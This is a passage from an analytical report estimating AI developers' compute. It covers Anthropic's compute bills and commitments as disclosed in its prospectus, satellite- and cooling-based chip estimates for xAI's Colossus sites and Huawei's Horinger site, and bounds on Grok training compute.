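Anthropic's reported spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion, but its 1.4 GW of power capacity was about 75% of OpenAI's 1.9 GW. The two percentages would have been equal if the companies had paid the same price per megawatt and grown at the same pace.

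Epoch AI suggests several explanations. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in 2025, so that the year's bill covered only a few months of it. It may pay less for each unit of compute because Amazon and Google designed many of the chips it uses. Those chips may also do less work per watt. Finally, the figures in the memo and the press reports may cover different things.

Lower efficiency explains only a little. Anthropic had 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 890 for OpenAI, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic still had 68% as many H100-equivalents as OpenAI. The late-growth explanation is easier to test now because the prospectus contains enough information to reconstruct the quarterly bills.

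### Complications of renting from several suppliers

Anthropic's mix of hardware probably matters less when estimating its chips from power than when estimating them from spending. For OpenAI, the mix strongly affected the estimate from power but not the one from spending. Epoch AI found that raising Trainium2's share of Anthropic's power from 20% to 80% lowers the fleet estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e. Prices may vary more between chip types. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs its owner 44% less per hour than a GB200 of similar speed. Google need not pass that saving on to a customer, but an analyst who applies an Nvidia rental price to Anthropic's whole bill will probably underestimate the number of chips.

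A second complication is that the two companies account differently for models sold through cloud platforms. A business can buy Claude through its Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud account. Anthropic pays for the compute used to serve these customers, counts everything they pay as its own revenue, and records the platform's cut as an expense. Microsoft paid for the servers behind its own sales of OpenAI's models, so Anthropic's compute bill includes a serving cost that OpenAI's leaves out.

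Epoch AI estimates that this compute was only about 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025. It started from a report that Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million in revenue share that year. If the partners kept 20% to 40% of sales, those sales were $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion, and Epoch AI settled on roughly $1 billion.

The platforms have become more important since then. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that they brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. That increase is about 35% of the revenue from platform sales, consistent with Epoch AI's range, although some of the fees went to other partners. If serving these customers cost as much per dollar of revenue as serving the rest, it took about $1.1 billion of compute, or 13% of Anthropic's whole bill. An analyst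 comparing Anthropic with OpenAI should subtract roughly that much from Anthropic's side. The adjustment doesn't resolve the conflict between spending and power, since it would probably lower both of Anthropic's figures.

Having several suppliers does give outsiders more places to look. SpaceX, which listed its shares in June 2026, revealed in its prospectus that Anthropic was paying it $1.25 billion a month, as Martin Cid Magazine reported. The lease centred on Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by the AI developer xAI. Anthropic had not yet published any accounts, so outsiders could not have found this expense, which comes to $15 billion a year, in its own documents.

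The lease payment alone isn't enough to work out the number of chips, though. At $2 an hour per chip, $1.25 billion a month would rent about 860,000 H100-equivalents, and at $4 an hour half as many. The $1.25 billion figure also went out of date quickly. In its prospectus, Anthropic puts the payments to SpaceXAI, as the business is now called, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which it expects in December 2026.

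### What the prospectus disclosed

Anthropic reports a single total for compute and infrastructure across all its workloads. It separately reports cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware used both figures to estimate how much of the total went to other uses.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
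| Cost of revenue | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Serving paying customers took at most 44% of the compute bill in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. These figures are upper limits, and the last row is a lower limit, because cost of revenue can include expenses other than compute.

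The last row also covers more than training. Anthropic's staff use Claude heavily, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Running the model for employees is technically inference, but much of its cost is counted as R&D.

In the prospectus, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource", so the same chips can serve customers during the day and run experiments at night. Even a complete list of its data centres would therefore not show how much compute went to research. Anthropic also records compute costs "as compute becomes available", so they reflect all the capacity it had, including any that stood idle.

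The amendment of 2 November put compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2026 at $18.8 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). More than half of this, $9.9 billion, came in the third quarter, when costs rose 382% from a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

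All these interim figures are unaudited. As late as 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still warned that the information in it "is not complete and may be changed". But it is a better source than a leaked memo, because American law holds a company liable for misstatements in a prospectus.

### Testing the earlier estimates

The earlier press figures are close to those in the draft prospectus. Reuters saw a confidential draft in September, and its report, published in Business Standard as *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), puts compute and infrastructure costs at $7.33 billion for 2025. That is 8% above the $6.8 billion reported earlier, and well within the 20% error that Epoch AI allowed. Reuters calls the 2025 figure a threefold rise from 2024, which implies about $2.4 billion for 2024, close to the $2.5 billion reported earlier. "Infrastructure"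 may include costs that a cloud bill does not, which could explain the 2025 gap.

The growth rates and ratios from the filing also make it possible to work out the bill for each quarter. For example, Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives that quarter's revenue as $11.56 billion, so compute cost about $5.56 billion. Similar steps give the other quarters:

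| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.94 billion | $1.39 billion | $2.05 billion | $2.95 billion |
| 2026 | $3.39 billion | $5.56 billion | $9.86 billion | – |

The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the least certain because it comes from subtracting nine months of filed figures from the total in the draft.

The new figures suggest a slightly smaller fleet at the end of 2024 than Epoch AI estimated. If spending grew as fast in early 2025 as it did between the first and second quarters, the annual rate of spending at the start of the year was about $3.1 billion. At $1.95 an hour, that pays for 181,000 H100e, which is 13% below Epoch AI's estimate of 209,000 and well within its interval.

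The quarterly bills show that spending rose late in 2025, with the fourth quarter accounting for 40% of the annual total. The geometric mean of the spending rates in that quarter and the next gives a year-end rate of $12.6 billion a year, about four times the rate at the start of the year. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI at year-end, instead of over the whole year, closes part of the gap between spending and power.

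| Measure | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Reported cloud spending in 2025 | 42% |
| The same, with Anthropic's $7.33 billion | 45% |
| Spending rate at the end of 2025 | 52% |
| H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 68% |
| Power at the end of 2025 | 74% |

The third row uses $24.4 billion a year for OpenAI, which comes from the smooth growth curve in the previous section. If OpenAI's rate was closer to $27 billion, as its 2026 budget suggests, the share falls to 47% and late growth explains much less.

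A difference in price could account for the rest. If Epoch AI's fleet estimates are right, Anthropic was paying about $1.21 per H100e-hour at the end of 2025 and OpenAI about $1.60. A discount of about a quarter is plausible because Anthropic's fleet has so many Trainium chips and TPUs, although no published contract confirms it.

The other possibility is that the memo overstated Anthropic's power. If Anthropic paid the same $1.60 as OpenAI, its year-end spending would cover 900,000 H100e, which would need about 1.04 GW. IT power would also be about 1.04 GW if the 1.4 GW were facility power with a PUE of 1.35. The 900,000 figure is just inside Epoch AI's range of 842,000 to 1.72 million. The new spending figures therefore make the lower half of that range more likely than the upper half, but they don't establish which explanation is correct.

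### From a half-year's bill to a ceiling on R&D compute

The first half of 2026 is a good period for a worked example, because the bill is known and short-term rentals had probably not yet distorted the price as much as they did later. The half-year had 181 days, or 4,344 hours. At $1.50 per H100e-hour the average fleet was:

**$8.95 billion ÷ (4,344 hours × $1.50) ≈ 1.37 million H100e**

The price, $1.50, is the weakest input. It is within SemiAnalysis's 2025 range for Nvidia chips. Prices have risen since then, but Trainium chips and TPUs probably pulled Anthropic's average down. At $1.20 the average fleet would be 1.72 million, and at $2.00 it would be 1.03 million.

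As a rough check, Epoch AI's median estimate is that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. At $1.50, the first quarter's bill pays for an average of only 1.05 million. Since the fleet was growing, either the price was below about $1.30 or Epoch AI's median is too high.

Subtracting the cost of revenue from the bill for the fleet gives an estimate of spending on R&D compute. If cost of revenue consists entirely of compute, that leaves $6.57 billion, or 73% of the bill. If a fifth of it went on other things, R&D could have had another $0.5 billion, or 7% more. Subtracting the compute used for free access to Claude would lower the estimate, but the example leaves it in because the aim is an upper bound.

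| Assumption | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Price per H100e-hour | $1.50 | $1.20 |
| Average fleet for all uses | 1.37 million H100e | 1.72 million H100e |
| Fleet left after serving paying customers | 1.01 million H100e | 1.26 million H100e |
| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Utilisation | 40% | 50% |
| R&D compute in six months, at most | 6.2e27 FLOP | 2e28 FLOP |

Both columns assume that a dollar bought as much compute for research as for serving, and that every chip ran for all 181 days at the efficiency of a large training run. Neither is realistic, because research chips are often idle or working less efficiently. Actual R&D compute was almost certainly well below 2e28 FLOP, and probably below the middle case too.

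Even the middle figure is 24 times the estimate for GPT-4.5, but it is very weak evidence of how much compute went into training any one Claude model. Anthropic's bill for those six months would have been the same whether it trained one model with 1.5e27 FLOP or ten models with 1.5e26 FLOP each. It could also have spent nearly everything on experiments. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) notes that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. Anthropic pays for the capacity either way, so postponing a run would cause no obvious change in its reported compute spending.

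Applying a ratio from other companies doesn't narrow the estimate much. At OpenAI and MiniMax, the largest run plausibly took 4% to 19% of R&D compute spending, which would put Anthropic's largest at 2.5e26 to 1.2e27 FLOP in the middle case. That fivefold range doesn't allow for errors in price or utilisation, and it depends on Anthropic having divided its compute in 2026 as the other two developers did earlier. It is also unclear whether Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, were trained before the end of June, after it, or both.

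Converting third-quarter spending into a number of chips can produce a large error if the assumed hourly price is wrong. Anthropic says that $5.0 billion of its compute in that quarter came from short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year deals. If all the compute cost $1.50 per H100e-hour, the quarter's $9.86 billion would pay for an average of 3.0 million H100e. If the short-term compute cost $3.00 an hour and the rest cost $1.50, the average would be 2.2 million.

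SpaceX may have been the main short-term supplier. Anthropic can leave that lease on 90 days' notice from early 2027, and three months at $1.25 billion a month would account for three-quarters of the $5.0 billion. Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near future, so its average price will be harder to estimate for later quarters than for the first half.

### Why the commitments run to $895 billion

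Anthropic also disclosed in the amendment that it has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure. That is 100 times its compute bill for the first half of 2026. Like OpenAI's planned spending, this total can't be used to estimate the current fleet, because much of the capacity will come from buildings and chips that don't exist yet.

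Several smaller totals appeared in the weeks before. They differ mostly because they count different contracts.

| Total | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | Prospectus, for the end of June | Minimum purchases, without equipment leases |
| $417 billion | Bloomberg, cited by Hindustan Times | Agreements made since the end of 2025 |
| $518 billion | Reuters, from the draft prospectus | Cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations at an earlier date |
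| Up to $807 billion | The New York Times, cited by The Indian Express | Named deals, including conditional amounts |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September |

Leases cause the most confusion. The $265.6 billion excludes $321 billion of leases, mostly for compute, that Anthropic had signed by the end of June but that had not yet begun. Adding the two gives $587 billion. Tom's Hardware counts another $245 billion in new minimum commitments after June, which brings the sum to $832 billion, within 7% of the official total. Some of the remaining difference came from deals that changed in the final week, when Anthropic raised its minimum commitment to Google from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

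Newspapers calculated the $807 billion figure by adding up the contracts themselves, because Anthropic left its own total blank in October, so it is not just an earlier version of the $895.4 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions that the newspapers' total mixes firm obligations with potential spending. It includes up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, although Anthropic could leave that contract by the middle of 2027 after paying only a small part of the amount. It also seems to include Anthropic's estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity due between 2028 and 2031, for which payments depend on what the suppliers deliver.

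The schedule of payments is more useful than the totals. About $447.5 billion is due before the end of 2030, and $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. That twelve-month figure is 1.8 times the annualized third-quarter rate of $39 billion, which suggests how fast the fleet may grow. But the amount Anthropic actually pays would change if it signed more short-term deals or left the SpaceXAI lease, and it could do either.

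Some of these contracts will make Anthropic's spending a less reliable guide to how much compute it uses. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts whether or not it needs the capacity, so if demand is lower than expected, a future bill could include a lot of unused compute. It has also agreed to pay about $161.2 billion in rent, excluding interest, for TPU equipment supplied by the chipmaker Broadcom. If Anthropic accounts for these leases as a form of borrowing, it will record part of their cost as interest, and an analyst who looks only at the compute line will undercount the chips.

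## xAI's Colossus: estimating chips from buildings, cooling and power supply

Some of the chips that Anthropic rents are in two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. xAI, which develops the Grok models, built both, and SpaceX took them over when it acquired xAI in February 2026. Anyone can photograph the sites from above, so an outsider can estimate how many chips they hold without seeing a bill or a contract. SpaceX has since disclosed chip counts for several parts of the sites, so the estimates can be checked.

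### From cooling fans to FLOP

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which a data centre has to move outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database starts from the size of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers use.

To find a site, the first step, Epoch AI usually starts from a news report, a company announcement or a permit. If these give only a county, it searches free Sentinel-2 satellite images, which are too coarse to show a fan but detailed enough to show freshly cleared land. It found Amazon's site in Madison County, Mississippi, this way, and recognised it because the buildings matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

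The next step is to get an image in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less, count the cooling units and identify their type. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans, while cooling towers evaporate water and have a few very large ones. Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so that the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of a unit give an estimate of the heat it can remove. Then:

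**IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Multiplying IT power by the peak PUE gives facility power.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. Its model estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW of cooling by standard industry conversions.

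The same steps work for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), a dated log of the site, records 121 air-cooled chillers in an image from September 2025, which Epoch AI thought could support 200 MW. The table's FLOP estimate is based on that figure and assumes that all of it was IT power and that the building held Nvidia's GB200s.

| Step | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 121 chillers at about 1.65 MW each | 200 MW |
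| Chips | 2,090 W per installed GB200 | 96,000 chips |
| H100-equivalents | 2.53 per GB200 | 242,000 |
| Compute in 30 days | 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation | 2.5e26 FLOP |

SpaceX later said that this first cluster had about 110,000 GB200s, so the chiller-based estimate was 13% too low. That is close, but it depends on knowing which chip the cluster uses. Assuming H100s instead would give only 138,000 H100-equivalents for the same 200 MW, half the true figure.

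For most sites, Epoch AI infers the chip type from its records of what the owner had bought by then. This would be circular for xAI, because Epoch AI's record of xAI's chips comes from its analysis of xAI's data centres. For Colossus, it relies instead on statements from xAI and its founder, Elon Musk.

### How far the cooling model can be wrong

Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, because the same unit removes different amounts of heat under different operating conditions. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. In other cases, it compared the model's predictions with reference values such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the predictions were between 77% and 118% of those values.

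Those results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned it partly on the same reference data. More generally, Epoch AI estimates that the model's figure for IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If the errors are log-normally distributed, 90% of estimates would fall within a factor of about 1.5.

Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard data centres pose the opposite problem, because they can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside.

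Permits and power equipment can help check estimates of a site's power capacity. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the application lists their number and size. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although the largest sites increasingly install less. Gas turbines also need permits, and substations are visible from above. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates from sources of this kind, ranging from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and settled on 147 MW.

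Even when sources agree on a building's capacity, it can be unclear when the chips inside start running. According to its *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI had listed 600 MW at Abilene as operational from 1 April 2026. Three weeks later, a post by Oracle, which runs the site, implied that only 200 MW was operational, and Epoch AI moved its date for the 600 MW to late May.

Companies can also announce construction milestones before reaching them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a site in the United Arab Emirates whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows that the builder hadn't finished the foundations.

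### Colossus 1: a grid connection too small for the chips

xAI began converting a former Electrolux factory into Colossus 1 in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) gives 100,000 H100s and 139 MW of IT power by 2 September that year, then 200,000 chips and 278 MW by February 2025. Another 30,000 chips from the newer Blackwell generation brought the site to 276,000 H100-equivalents and 340 MW in July 2025.

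This fits well with SpaceX's account of the first phase, in which xAI brought about 100,000 H100s online in 122 days, with about 130 MW of "compute power". Counting 122 days from Epoch AI's construction date gives 24 August, nine days before its date for the full 100,000.

The grid connection would have been a poor guide to the number of chips. In May 2025 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW and would probably get another 150 MW in the autumn. An outsider who treated 150 MW as the facility's whole supply and assumed a PUE of 1.4 would have estimated that it could run 74,000 H100s, but the building already held 200,000.

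Gas turbines on the site supplied much of the difference. Aerial photographs from April 2025 show 35 of them, although xAI had applied for permits for only 15. An estimate based only on the utility's figure and the permits would have been too low.

Estimates based on the cooling equipment were less misleading but imprecise. FAS reports that Epoch AI's calculations for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, which covers every figure proposed for the finished site.

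Epoch AI's timeline also shows a temporary drop in computing capacity that may not have happened. In September 2025 an image showed that xAI had removed some of the chillers while it was still installing cooling towers. Epoch AI therefore lowered its estimates for the site from 340 to 268 MW and from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents. It restored the higher figures from 7 November because a third substation was due to start supplying power that autumn. xAI did remove cooling equipment, but it is a guess that it also switched off a quarter of its computing capacity for seven weeks.

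The final size of Colossus 1 is better established. When Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would rent the whole site, it described the site as having more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's figures were 340 MW and 230,000 GPUs.

### Colossus 2 and SpaceX's prospectus

SpaceX described the clusters at Colossus 2 in its May 2026 prospectus and again in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Epoch AI matched each cluster to its satellite images.

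| Phase | Chips, according to SpaceX | "Compute power", according to SpaceX | Epoch AI's running total of IT power | Epoch AI's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | About 110,000 GB200s | About 210 MW | 239 MW | October 2025 |
| Second cluster | 110,000 GB300s | 220 MW | 490 MW | April 2026 |
| Expansion | At least 220,000 GB300s | Over 400 MW | 946 MW | June 2026 |

Epoch AI's estimate of 946 MW of IT power is SpaceX's own figure of 830 MW multiplied by 1.14. The multiplier is Epoch AI's usual allowance for other IT equipment, which it added because it took SpaceX's "compute power" to mean the power of the chip servers alone. Epoch AI used satellite images to get the dates and check the size. By June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the power supply about 900 MW. Both figures are within about 10% of 946 MW, a smaller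 gap than the cooling model's usual error.

xAI put many of the gas turbines that power Colossus across the state border in Mississippi, so an outsider who bought images of only the Memphis site wouldn't have seen them.

SpaceX's total is harder to reconcile with its parts. The company says that Colossus 1 and 2 "collectively provide approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power", and Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for its estimates of developers' fleets cites a later SpaceX presentation that dates this capacity to 31 March 2026. The three clusters that SpaceX describes as online add up to only 560 MW. Including the later additions to Colossus 1, at Nvidia's standard server power, brings the total to about 740 MW.

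The remaining 260 MW could be part of the expansion, if SpaceX counted equipment that it had installed but not yet switched on. The later presentation calls the gigawatt "nameplate" capacity, which would fit this explanation. Alternatively, the gigawatt could include cooling, since Epoch AI's figure of 830 MW of IT power for the two sites in early April, multiplied by a PUE of 1.2, is about 1.0 GW. However, SpaceX mentions additional power for data-centre operations, which suggests that the gigawatt excludes cooling.

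SpaceX's accounts provide a rough check on physical estimates of Colossus's capacity. Its AI business reported capital expenditure of $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI puts spending on Colossus in 2024 at $6 billion. At Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the combined $26.4 billion would pay for about 0.7 GW. SpaceX says it built Colossus 2 for considerably less than the industry norm, so the money could have bought more capacity than that. But Epoch AI's figure for servers and networking alone is $26 billion per gigawatt, so a full gigawatt would have left almost nothing for buildings. If spending looks too low for the estimated capacity, leased chips or unpaid bills could also explain the gap.

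Public claims had been further from the evidence a few months earlier. On 17 January 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational as the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* contrasted this with about 350 MW of cooling visible in satellite images. In Epoch AI's log, only the first cluster was running that week, with 239 MW of IT power. xAI had presumably installed some of the cooling before the servers, so even an accurate cooling estimate would have overstated the chips in use.

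Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) was also too optimistic, predicting that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026. By Epoch AI's later timeline, with a PUE of 1.4, the site had about 690 MW in April and 1.3 GW in June.

The largest remaining uncertainty is when each cluster started. SpaceX gives construction times without start or end dates. It says the first cluster at Colossus 2 took 91 days, but Epoch AI's images show land clearing 233 days before the date Epoch AI assigns to the cluster. SpaceX must have started counting at a later stage.

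SpaceX also says the second cluster took 64 days "following the initial cluster". If those days began when the first cluster came online in mid-October, the second was running by 22 December 2025, more than three months before Epoch AI's date. But Epoch AI's image from 13 January 2026 shows that the new cooling wasn't quite finished, which is evidence against the earlier date.

Any estimate of xAI's chips at the end of 2025 depends heavily on when its second cluster started running. Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that any of that cluster was running by the end of the year, and its median estimate for the company is 635,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 587,000 to 787,000. If the whole cluster was running, the total was about 890,000. The chip counts are about as well documented as any in this field, but the year-end figure could still be off by 40% because the cluster's start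 date is uncertain.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4: how long the chips worked

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 4.6e26 FLOP to train, and that Grok 4, released that July, took about 5e26. xAI hasn't published an operation count for either. Knowing the building narrows down the chips, but the training time has to come from somewhere else:

**200,000 chips × 2.59 million seconds × 9.89e14 FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 2e26 FLOP in 30 days**

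Training on the whole site would use 3e26 FLOP over six weeks or 1e27 over five months. Both durations are plausible, and photographs of the building don't help to choose between them.

The table shows how long each model would have taken if Epoch AI's figures are right, again in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.

| Chips working on the run | Grok 3 (4.6e26 FLOP) | Grok 4 (5e26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
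| 100,000 | 135 days | 146 days |
| 150,000 | 90 days | 98 days |
| 200,000 | 67 days | 73 days |

The site's timeline limits how much computation it could have done before Grok 3's release. xAI released the model 168 days after Epoch AI's date for the first 100,000 chips. Those chips alone could have performed at most 5.7e26 FLOP in that time, and training Grok 3 on them would have used four-fifths of that. This would have left little room for running experiments and for finishing and testing the model. But xAI was installing the second 100,000 chips during the same months. If they arrived at a steady pace, the site could have performed 8.6e26 FLOP before the release, and Grok 3 would have needed a little over half of that.

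The limit is looser for Grok 4. All 200,000 chips were available for the 142 days between the two releases, enough for 9.7e26 FLOP. If xAI built Grok 4 on Grok 3's pre-training, Epoch AI had already counted some of Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in its total for Grok 3, and the site did less than 5e26 FLOP of new training for the model between February and July.

These limits would double if xAI trained in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation. They also exclude chips at other sites, such as the 20,000 H100s that xAI rented from Oracle to train Grok 2. xAI may well have kept those chips, but they would add only a tenth to a fleet of 200,000.

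Epoch AI's cost estimate for Grok 4, roughly $500 million, gives some idea of the assumptions behind its compute estimate of 5e26 FLOP. At $2 an hour, $500 million pays for 250 million H100-hours. To reach 5e26 FLOP, each chip would have to run at 56% of its 16-bit rating, which is above the range Epoch AI considers typical, or 28% of its 8-bit rating. At $1.39 an hour, the owner's cost calculated earlier, the required share of the 16-bit rating falls to an ordinary 39%. The two estimates are therefore consistent if Epoch AI assumed either 8-bit arithmetic or a price well below $2, though this isn't evidence that either estimate is correct.

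### What electricity use could add

The power figures so far are for capacity, the most power a site can use. Epoch AI says that data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. For Colossus 1, which has a capacity of 340 MW, that would be an average of 204 to 272 MW.

Measured energy would be more useful than capacity because it reflects both the number of chips and how long they ran. At the installed power per H100 used earlier, a gigawatt-hour powers about 688,000 H100-hours, or close to 1e24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP would have taken about 510 GWh, excluding cooling. An outsider with monthly meter readings for Colossus 1 could have put an upper limit on its total compute without guessing the length of any run, though that total would include experiments and inference.

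The public evidence about Colossus mostly concerns the power available to xAI, not the energy it used. The utility's 150 MW figure is what xAI could take from the grid, not its monthly consumption. The number of gas turbines is also an unreliable guide to use. FAS counted 12 turbines at Colossus 1 in an image from October 2025, down from 35 in April, but Epoch AI estimates that the site had slightly more working compute than before. xAI had begun removing turbines after residents complained, and the grid was due to take over more of the supply. Someone who used turbine emissions as a proxy for computing would probably have concluded, wrongly, that activity had collapsed.

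Heat is more closely tied to chip activity. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to work out when a data centre has started operating. FAS suggests satellites as a next step because HotSat-2, a thermal satellite launched in March 2026 with 3.5-metre resolution, could detect waste heat from roofs, chillers and substations. An analyst estimating megawatts from such an image would still have to account for the weather and the type of cooling, and each image would show only one moment.

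Ordinary satellite images also contain some signs of activity. Satellites usually record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears. Epoch AI used these smears to date the opening of buildings at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. In March 2026, it also saw water vapour above the cooling towers of one building there, and none above another building that still had a crane over it. These signs are decent evidence that a building is running, but they give little idea of how hard, because a still image doesn't show the fans' speed.

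Distinguishing training from inference would take much finer data. A large training run can cause sudden swings in power use, as training Llama 3.1 did, whereas power use for public inference probably varies more smoothly as users come and go. Reinforcement learning would blur the distinction because much of it is inference. Colossus 2 also has large batteries, which could smooth out sudden changes before they reach the grid.

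Even a clear sign of training wouldn't identify the model, because a single electricity meter would measure the combined power use of everyone computing at the site. According to a passage of SpaceX's May prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), xAI was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while SpaceX leased part of the capacity there to Anthropic. Epoch AI also lists Cursor, which makes a programming tool and now belongs to SpaceX, among the users.

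### Horinger: the same power with different chips

An analyst who knew Colossus's power supply could usually guess its chips, since xAI bought Nvidia's latest. The same kind of guess would be badly wrong for Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the site 170 MW of IT power and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
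|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Colossus 1 | 340 MW | 276,000 | 812 |
| Horinger, August 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |

Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its compute, a comparison Ben Cottier highlights in his November 2026 report on the site, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An outsider who measured the cooling perfectly but assumed the same chips as at Colossus 2 would have estimated 200,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times the actual number. That error is much larger than the cooling model's typical error.

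The reason is Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger holds about 112,000 of them, nearly all 910Cs. Each uses about 1,510 W of IT power, slightly more than an H100, but performs about 72% as much computation.

Comparisons with Colossus 2 also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW on 6 November, but by the end of the month Epoch AI listed it at 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. By the later count, Horinger has 5.5% of Colossus 2's compute.

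The estimate also depends on how full the building is. Epoch AI reduces Horinger's chip count using a report that about 76% of the racks in the surrounding district are in use. If Huawei had filled every rack, the compute would be about 30% higher, but the cooling towers would look the same in a photograph because their number depends on how much the building can hold.

Chip type matters even more for the forecast. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) reports that a 6 November revision raised Horinger's projected eventual power slightly, from 346 to 351 MW, but cut its projected compute from 168,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI now expects a building due in early 2028 to hold a newer Huawei chip, the Ascend 950DT. That building would add 135 MW but only about 37,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 270 per megawatt. By this 8-bit measure, the newer chip would do less computation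 per watt than the chips already there, so an analyst who assumed that each generation is more efficient would wrongly expect efficiency to rise.

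## Google DeepMind and Meta: dividing a parent company's chips

xAI used nearly all of Colossus itself until May 2026, so counting the chips in the buildings was almost the same as counting the developer's chips. That doesn't work for Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, or for Meta Superintelligence Labs, the successor to Meta AI. Both are divisions of companies that own far more chips than their AI labs use, and neither has published a compute bill or a power figure.

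Epoch AI estimates each lab's compute from the number of chips its parent company owns, the share of those chips that are running, and the share of running chips that the lab gets. The chip count draws on company accounts and is fairly precise. The lab's share is largely guesswork and accounts for most of the uncertainty in the results.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a buyer's chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue between chip models, mostly using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each part by an average price taken from press and analyst reports:

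**chips sold = revenue from a chip model ÷ average price**

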